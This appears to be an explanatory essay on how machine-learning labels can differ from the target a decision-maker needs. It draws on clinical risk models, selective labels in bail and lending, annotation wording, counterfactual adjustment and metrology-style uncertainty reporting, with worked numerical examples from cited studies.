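"The risk of death" can have several meanings if patients may start a treatment after the prediction. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) distinguish four. Suppose 100 people join a waiting list for a liver transplant. Within a year, 20 die waiting, 50 receive a transplant, and 30 are still waiting. Five of the 50 die after the operation.

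| Meaning of "risk" | People counted | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with or without a transplant | 20 + 5 | 25% |
| Death or transplant, whichever comes first | 20 + 50 | 70% |
| Death before any transplant | 20 | 20% |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 20 + an unknown number of the 50 | 20–70% |

The first three are legitimate labels, and developers can count them without error. The fourth is the one that helps decide whether a patient needs a transplant, but it isn't in the records, because nobody knows how many of the 50 would have died without one. Surgeons tend to operate on people who need a liver soonest, so the answer could be well above 20%.

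The same ambiguity affects QRISK3, a calculator that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers used records of people who were not taking statins at the start, but ignored whether those people started statins later. QRISK3 therefore estimates the risk under usual prescribing. Doctors often use such scores to decide whom to treat. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) points out that this use implicitly assumes the score is the risk without treatment.

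Suppose a group of patients has a 12% risk without statins, and half of them soon start taking a statin that cuts their risk by a third. The group's recorded risk will be 10%. A clinic that offers statins to everyone above 11% would then turn these patients away, even though the 10% figure is low partly because other doctors prescribed statins to similar patients. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that misreading the score in this way could lead to undertreatment, though they don't estimate how often it does.

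### Outcomes that nobody observes

The pneumonia researchers knew whether every patient had died, but in many settings an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person, and judges do not release defendants at random.

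Suppose half of the defendants with a certain criminal record have relatives who will make sure they return to court. The judge can see the relatives in the courtroom, but nobody records that they were there. The judge releases only those defendants, and 10% of them fail to return, whereas 40% of the others would have. A model trained on the outcomes will predict 10% for everyone with that record. If a court relied on it and released them all, 25% would fail to return. The model would still look well calibrated on a test set, because the test set would also contain only defendants whom judges had released.

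More cases from the same courts would have the same gap. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* reports that the usual adjustments for unrepresentative samples often fail too, even when the data include everything relevant to the decision. For example, if judges never release people with a certain record, there are no outcomes for them to reweight.

Biopsy results are selective labels too, because a pathologist can find melanoma only in a lesion someone chose to remove. Treating untested lesions as harmless would introduce the same kind of error as treating a blank diabetes entry as "healthy".

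Selective labels also make it hard to compare a model with the people it might replace. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls facing this problem as a consultant on small loans. Suppose loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 60 of the borrowers default. A model would have approved 550 of those borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted, plus 150 applicants whom the officers turned down. Nobody knows how many of those 150 would have defaulted, so the model's total could be anywhere from 30 to 180 of its 700 borrowers, or 4% to 26%. The officers' default rate was 10%, so the records cannot show whether the model or the officers would do better.

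A randomised trial can measure whether a model's advice helps loan officers tell good borrowers from bad ones, even though nobody observes what refused applicants would have done with a loan. D'Amour explains this 2025 result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the trial, some officers receive the model's advice and others do not. Random assignment means that both groups should see about the same number of applicants who would default if they got a loan. If the advised officers approve 20 fewer of these applicants, they must have refused about 20 more. The trial can only narrow the range of possible answers about how well the model would do if it decided alone.

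### Accurate forecasts and harmful decisions

A model's accuracy can even improve while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical centre reserves it for the patients predicted by a model to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients it was helping.

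Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones, and everyone receives radiotherapy before the change. After six months, 70 patients in the first group and 50 in the second are alive. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but without it only 30 in the second would survive. The table compares this case with a preventive drug that nobody received until a model identified the people at highest risk. Of 2,000 people, 1,000 have a 20% risk of a heart attack, which the drug cuts to 8%, and the other 1,000 have a 5% risk. The ranking score is the chance that the model correctly orders a random person with the outcome and a random person without it, counting a tie as half.

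| Use of the model | Harm before | Harm after | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours | 80 deaths | 100 deaths | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Give a drug to people at high risk | 250 heart attacks | 130 heart attacks | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Someone who monitored only the ranking score would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the beneficial one. In the radiotherapy case, patients with a poor forecast do even worse once they lose treatment, which makes them easier to tell apart from the rest. The drug makes high-risk people more like everyone else, and so harder to tell apart.

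In both cases, comparing predicted risks with observed rates (a calibration check) would show that something had changed, but not whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that improves patients' outcomes should therefore lose its calibration.

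Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy of treating everyone or no one. The proofs do not show how often such harm occurs in real hospitals. In simulations of that setting, however, harmful policies appeared without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the ranking score by more than 0.1. The researchers also found that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance, which would not reliably detect this kind of harm.

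The radiotherapy example also complicates Tal's argument, because it shows that the outcome under equal care is only sometimes the right target. All the patients in the old records had received the same treatment, so the model was right about what would happen under equal care, yet using it still did harm. To decide who should get a scarce or unpleasant treatment, a doctor needs to know how much each patient would gain from it, by comparing their outcomes with and without it. Tal allows for this by noting that doctors may need predictions under several treatments.

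### Does a model promise anything more than actual outcomes?

Defenders of ordinary accuracy can reply that nobody designed these models to predict imaginary scenarios. On this view, the pneumonia model succeeded because it correctly predicted who would die in those hospitals, and the mistake would have been using it for something else.

Tal answers that this confuses the intended label with the target variable. A correct record of a death is observable and stands in for what the doctor wants to know. Whether it is a good stand-in depends on how the doctor defines the target and on what else affected the death, and matching the records cannot settle either.

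This reply is strong against developers who tell doctors that a score measures the model's accuracy for choosing treatments. It is weaker against those who state clearly that their model predicts deaths under existing care. Their claim is true, and whether to call the model "accurate" is partly a matter of definition. But the people who use the predictions also need to know what the model predicts. *From algorithms to action* explains that such a model assumes doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before, and a doctor who uses it to decide whether to change treatment may break that assumption.

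### Decisions that depend on actual outcomes

Other users need to know what will happen under existing care. A hospital planning its intensive-care beds for next winter has to count the asthmatics it will send there. An insurer estimating deaths among 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them asthmatic, should expect 95 deaths at the recorded rates, but would get 110 if it used the asthmatics' risk without intensive care. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the pneumonia model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

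In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) defend a wider role for such predictions, responding to an article that called prediction models without a causal basis possibly "futile at best". They point out that patients want to know their likely future under the care they will receive, and that a high risk under current care can identify people who need more help. One of their examples is OxMIV, which estimates the chance that someone with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Clinicians can offer people with high scores extra support, such as treatment for drug misuse or help with housing.

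This objection holds, and it limits where Tal's argument applies. If the target is the actual outcome, accurate labels on a representative sample measure it. Tal accepts that matching labels is useful for checking how well a model generalises within its data and may be enough for low-stakes uses such as recommending products to shoppers.

A low risk under current care is not a good reason to take treatment away, because the treatment may be what keeps the risk low. The 5% rate among asthmatics might be a reason to give extra help to someone else first, but not to send asthmatics home. A high risk under current care can be a good reason to add treatment, provided that the treatment works for people like the patient.

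### Is this just another proxy?

Another objection is that "target specification bias" is a new name for a familiar problem. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness was also trained on accurate labels for the wrong target, and researchers already call such labels proxies.

The pneumonia label is not a proxy under Tal's narrower definition, because the label and the target are both deaths and differ only in the care patients receive. This distinction affects the remedy, because developers can often replace a proxy such as cost with a better label from the same database, but a hospital's records don't include the deaths that would have occurred under different care.

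If "proxy" means any imperfect stand-in, the word already covers both cases, and Tal concedes that some people might use it that way. The underlying idea was not new in 2023 either, since Van Geloven and colleagues had already shown how a prediction's meaning depends on how developers handle treatment. The objection therefore weakens the term's claim to novelty, but it does not make the problem any smaller.

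### Assumptions that data cannot fully check

The most serious objection is that a counterfactual target may be impossible to measure. Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that researchers need in order to estimate the risk without treatment from ordinary records:

- Exchangeability means that, after allowing for the recorded features, treated and untreated patients would have had the same risk without treatment.
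- Consistency means that an untreated patient's outcome would be the same in the imagined scenario as in reality.
- Positivity means that some patients of every relevant kind went without the treatment.

Positivity fails completely in the invented pneumonia example because every asthmatic went to intensive care. The records therefore contain no information about asthmatics on ordinary wards, and the 20% figure would have to come from another source.

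Real hospitals probably made some exceptions, but researchers could draw wrong conclusions from those too. Suppose doctors kept a few asthmatics with mild pneumonia on an ordinary ward, and 8% of them died. That figure would understate the risk for all asthmatics without intensive care, because the others were sicker. Researchers can allow for the difference if the records show how ill each patient was. If the doctors relied on something that nobody recorded, such as how a patient looked, exchangeability fails and researchers cannot detect this from the data. The problem is harder when treatment changes over time with a patient's condition, because researchers then need repeated measurements of everything that influenced each decision.

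Even the explanation of the asthma pattern rests partly on judgement. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, reports that the doctors in the project thought asthmatics probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. If so, some of the reduction in deaths came from early arrival, and the size of the correction depends on what the doctor wants to hold constant. A doctor deciding about a patient who has already arrived early should not assess that patient as if they had come late. Tal leaves such choices to people who know the field, and acknowledges that patients, doctors and insurers may want to hold different things constant.

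Checking the finished model is difficult for the same reason. Seyedsalehi and colleagues note that no set of observational records contains each patient's outcome both with and without treatment, so developers cannot simply count how many predictions match the outcomes. Methods for testing these predictions exist, but they have received much less attention than methods for making them.

This objection stands, and it should make people cautious about any precise counterfactual estimate. But it does not justify using the 5% figure to decide who can go home. That also requires an assumption about unseen outcomes, because it assumes asthmatics would do just as well without intensive care. The doctors had good reason to think that false.

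## What narrows the gap between labels and the target?

Developers can narrow the gap by collecting a label closer to the target, estimating unobserved outcomes, choosing the target more carefully, or reporting accuracy against the target instead of the labels. Each approach rests on assumptions that developers cannot fully check using the records.

### Asking patients instead of radiologists

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in studies of white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain could come from factors outside the knee, such as stress, or from problems inside it that the grade doesn't measure, and orthopaedic treatment makes sense only for the latter.

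In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the two explanations by changing the label. They trained a network on 25,049 X-ray images to predict mainly how much pain patients reported in each knee, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores averaged 10.6 points worse. The gap shrank by 9%, to 9.7 points, when they compared patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, and by 43%, to 6.1 points, when they compared patients with the same predicted pain. The network's only input was X-rays, so a good part of the unexplained pain probably has a cause inside the knee.

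The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. About 17% of the training patients were Black. The researchers retrained the network without them and compared it with networks trained on five sets of the same size that left out other patients instead. The network trained without Black patients still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the standard grade did, but the networks trained with them averaged 4.9 times as much.

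The researchers also simulated a rule that offers knee replacement to people with both severe pain and severe arthritis. When they measured severity by predicted pain instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that the extra operations would help, since the study did not follow surgical decisions or their results.

The network may have predicted pain from clues unrelated to the joint. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, used knee X-rays from the same national project to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks ranked a random abstainer above a random non-abstainer 63% of the time for beans and 73% for beer, although neither habit is visible in a knee. Such networks can pick up differences in X-ray equipment, for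 example. Pierson and colleagues had checked for this by leaving each of the five recruitment sites out of training in turn and testing on the missing one. The network still accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. This is reassuring, but the fall from 43% could mean that the network used some site-specific clues.

The predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees (the grade explained 10%), so they are better suited to comparing groups than to judging one patient's pain. The new label also records pain under existing treatment, so a patient on strong painkillers may report less pain than the knee would otherwise cause, much as intensive care lowered the asthmatics' death rate.

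Pain reports are also harder to get. According to slides published by the National Academies, every hospital has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but far fewer X-rays are paired with patients' accounts of their pain.

### Is the feature present, or is the rule broken?

Developers can sometimes get better labels by asking annotators a different question. Suppose a website bans obscene comments. It could ask annotators whether each comment contains obscene language and treat every "yes" as a violation, or it could show them the rule and ask whether the comment breaks it. Logically, the two methods should give the same labels.

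In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that workers who reported an item's features produced different labels from workers who judged whether it broke a rule. The researchers invented a dress code, a school-meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a set of forum guidelines. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and had its own set of 2,000 pictures or comments. For each item, 20 online workers reported which features were present without seeing the rule, and another 20 judged whether the item broke the rule. If a worker in the first group reported any of the banned features, the researchers counted that as a violation.

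The labels from workers who only reported features showed more violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. A difference of that size can reverse a majority vote. If 60% of workers call a dog "large" but only 45% think it breaks the rule against large dogs, the two majority votes give that dog opposite labels.

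The gap remained even when the researchers told the first group what the question was for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office, so missing context didn't explain it. One possible reason for the gap is that people give others the benefit of the doubt when an answer amounts to an accusation.

Models trained on the feature reports predicted too many violations. They lost about as much accuracy, measured against the second group's verdicts, as they would have from adding 20–40% label noise or discarding 50–95% of the data. For the comments, training on the verdicts instead raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

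This remedy assumes that the target is what people would decide when they apply the rule. That is reasonable for a website that wants to automate its moderators' judgement, unless the moderators are prejudiced. For such cases, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest collecting fresh judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, which costs more than reusing old decisions. The judges in their study were crowd workers applying made-up rules, so the gap might be smaller or larger for trained moderators.

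### Adjusting for the reasons behind treatment

Annotators can't label an outcome that never happened, so a counterfactual target has to be estimated. In the invented pneumonia example, every asthmatic went to intensive care, so the records contained nothing from which to estimate how they would have fared without it. Records from another hospital could help if it kept some asthmatics on an ordinary ward and recorded how severe each case was.

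| Severity | All asthmatics | Kept on the ward | Died on the ward | Death rate on the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 600 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild | 400 | 300 | 15 | 5% |

Another 53 of the 600 in intensive care died, so a model trained on all the records learns a risk of 98 in 1,000, or 9.8%. The risk among ward patients alone is 45 in 400, or 11%. That still underestimates the risk if every asthmatic stayed on the ward, because the doctors kept mostly mild cases there.

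Adjustment takes the ward's death rate at each level of severity and weights it by that level's share of all asthmatics:

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%.

The result is right only if, among equally severe cases, the patients on the ward had the same underlying risk as those in intensive care. Suppose the doctors also considered how strong patients looked, without recording it, and kept the 100 strongest-looking severe cases on the ward. If 40% of the other 500 severe cases would have died on the ward, the true figure is (30 + 200 + 20) / 1,000, or 25%. The records would be the same either way, so analysing them can't show whether the true figure is 20% or 25%.

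Adjustment also needs some patients of every relevant kind on the ward. If the ward has no patients of one kind, predictions for that kind are pure extrapolation, as *Adversary-Free Counterfactual Prediction via Information-Regularized Representations* (2025) puts it.

Even a record of every relevant variable doesn't always determine an individual's outcome, because different causal structures can produce the same data and still imply different outcomes. *CAFE* (2026) therefore combines the predictions of the plausible structures into a range of possible outcomes, instead of picking one structure. The paper tests this method in realistic manufacturing and grape-growing settings.

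Medical researchers have more often assumed a structure. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) presents models that estimate a patient's risk under different preventive treatments and update the estimate at each visit. The better of the two new models had an average calibration error of about 0.1 percentage points. However, the researchers had to assume they knew how the treatments affect the risk factors, and good calibration alone would not show that this assumption was correct.

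### What randomisation adds

If the hospital assigned asthmatics to the ward or to intensive care by lottery, the two groups would be alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The ward's death rate would then be near 25%, even if nobody knew what the doctors had noticed.

Such a trial would be unethical, because it would withhold care that doctors have good reason to think asthmatics need. Trials are easier to justify when doctors don't know which treatment is better. But a trial big enough to measure a treatment's average effect may be too small to train a model that gives different risks to many kinds of patients. With 500 patients on the ward, the 95% margin of error around a 25% death rate is about 4 percentage points, and for a subgroup of 50 it is 12 points. Developers could still train the model on adjusted hospital records and use the trial to check its average predictions.

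Random testing can also help with selective labels, where an earlier decision determines who gets a label. Suppose dermatologists leave 10,000 spots alone because they look harmless. If the clinic offers biopsies for a random 500 of them and finds five melanomas, the estimated rate is 1%, or about 100 missed melanomas. The sample is small, so the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 230. Biopsies also leave scars, and if worried patients accept more often than others, the sample is no longer random. Random testing would be harder for a court, which would have to release a random sample of defendants.

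A hospital that treats everyone whose risk score is above a threshold can unintentionally create something close to an experiment. Patients just above and just below the threshold should be nearly alike apart from the treatment, so the difference in their outcomes estimates its effect. This method stops working when the hospital keeps updating its model and threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes calculating the score each patient would have received under earlier versions of the model, and matching patients on those scores. The estimate still applies only to patients similar to those near a threshold, and reveals little about the sickest patients, whom every version of the model would have selected.

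### Choosing what to predict

Someone has to define a target before anyone can estimate it. Tal recommends that developers ask what their labels record, what the labels are meant to record, and how that differs from the target as its users define it. Researchers ask the last question least often.

Inspecting the model can help answer this question. A readable model exposed the asthma pattern, and doctors could then explain it. But inspection is less useful with images. Pierson and colleagues could map which parts of an X-ray influenced the predicted pain (mostly those around the joint), but could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Even a readable rule shows only an association, and someone who knows the field has to work out where it came from.

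Experts also have to decide which conditions to hold equal. Tal points out that it makes little sense to allocate care to children with asthma according to the diagnosis they would have received as adults, because the tests and treatments differ too much. The imagined scenario can also treat people differently. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) gives the example of predicting what would happen if only 10% of people had access to a treatment. A hospital about to lose intensive-care beds might need that kind of prediction. Tal recommends consulting patients, doctors and insurers when they want different conditions held equal.

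People can lose sight of the target when software makes accuracy easy to see. In *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) asked 48 students with some training in machine learning to choose labels from a survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. The labels were meant to identify students whose mental health or academic performance had suffered. Participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey answers or join two with "or", which gave 55 possible labels. The software trained a model on any label they tried and immediately showed what share of the positive cases the model found.

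Each participant did two tasks, with two of four versions of the software. One version gave no recommendations. The other three ranked the labels by relevance to the aim, by the model's performance, or by both. A language model estimated relevance from the wording, and its estimates agreed with people's judgements about as well as people agreed with each other.

Participants who saw no relevance scores chose labels that were easier to predict but less relevant, even without recommendations. On average, those participants began with relevant labels and drifted towards ones with better results. They seem not to have noticed, because participants rated their final choices "moderately relevant" whichever version they had used. Showing relevance scores largely prevented the drift. People who saw both rankings took 286 seconds on average, compared with 402 for those without recommendations, although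 that difference could be due to chance.

The participants were students, and experts might resist the temptation better. An expert might also disagree with a relevance score based on wording, because such a score can miss a causal connection. Still, the results suggest that tools for building models quickly should not display accuracy alone.

Knowing that a label is wrong does not always stop a project. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, examined ten papers about tools that use text from health records to support clinical decisions. In three, the label did not match the stated medical goal, and the developers knew it:

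- A tool for sorting referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists was supposed to follow the hospital's priority criteria. It learned from past decisions that often predated the criteria, because relabelling them would have taken too long.
- A tool for detecting depression in cancer patients was supposed to help with underdiagnosis, but its labels were recorded diagnoses. Patients whom doctors had overlooked therefore counted as not depressed.
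- A tool for back pain was supposed to find the best treatment. Its labels showed where patients had been referred, and nobody had recorded whether they got better.

All three teams carried on by emphasising goals the data could support, such as saving time or measuring whether extra text improved predictions. These goals can be worthwhile. The papers discussed the mismatch openly in their main text, but their summaries were less clear. The back-pain paper's abstract still described the model as "suggesting optimal treatments".

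Kernahan and colleagues recommend designing datasets around the medical goal, deciding in advance what result would end the project, and reporting a tool's value to its users separately from its scientific value. Their sample is too small to show how common the problem is. They judged the labels from published descriptions, so they may have missed mismatches in the other seven papers.

### Judging a clock against a definition

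Even a carefully chosen label usually leaves some gap, and Tal argues that developers should estimate it and include it when they report accuracy. Tal bases this approach on metrology, the science of measurement.

The second is officially defined as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in a caesium-133 atom. The definition assumes an atom undisturbed by other atoms, magnetic fields or heat, which no laboratory can provide. More than a dozen primary clocks around the world come close, but their conditions differ slightly, so they tick at slightly different rates.

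Scoring a model only by how well it matches its labels misses errors in the labels, just as judging a clock only by how well it matches a primary clock misses the primary clock's own error. If the primary clock runs two units fast compared with the definition of the second, a cheaper clock that agrees with it exactly is also two units fast. Metrologists therefore estimate how far the primary clock departs from the definition, and account for that estimate and its uncertainty when they calibrate other clocks against it. Checking a pulse oximeter against arterial blood works in a similar way if the checker also allows for errors in the blood test.

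To estimate the departure, they need to know how the clock would behave under conditions they can't create. For example, collisions between caesium atoms can shift the clock's frequency. Suppose a clock runs three units above a steady reference at one density of atoms and five units above it at twice that density. If the shift is proportional to density, the clock would run one unit above the reference at zero density. The extrapolation has its own error, about 2.2 times that of a single reading if the two readings are equally uncertain and independent. That error becomes one component of the clock's stated uncertainty.

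A clinical model could come with a similar statement. The statement would begin with a definition, such as "the risk of death for asthmatics with pneumonia if all of them stayed on an ordinary ward", and then list the known departures from it, with a correction and an uncertainty for each. The table does this for the hospital above. It assumes that experts think unrecorded reasons for treatment could add 0 to 5 percentage points to the risk, and that risks vary somewhat between hospitals.

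| Component | Estimate or correction | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ward death rate, adjusted for severity | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Unrecorded reasons for treatment | +2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Differences between hospitals | 0 | 2.0 points |
| Total | 22.5% | 3.7 points |

If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. Doubling the combined uncertainty gives a range of roughly 15% to 30%. The recorded death rate of 9.8% is much more precise, with a standard uncertainty of only 0.9 points, but it estimates a different quantity from the one the doctor asked about.

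The comparison with clocks is weakest in the second row. Metrologists can change the density of atoms and measure the effect, whereas the hospital has only its experts' opinion about what the doctors noticed. If that opinion is wrong, the range is wrong too. Metrologists also share one definition of the second, while different users of a medical model may need different targets and therefore separate statements.

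In 2023 Tal wrote that methods for reporting this kind of information in machine learning were still at an early stage. Later work has supplied some of what is needed. For example, *CAFE* expresses uncertainty about the causal structure as a range of outcomes, and *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* gives calibration figures for predictions under chosen treatments. A full statement for a clinical model would list every known departure from the target and give an uncertainty for each, but this is still closer to a proposal than to an established practice.
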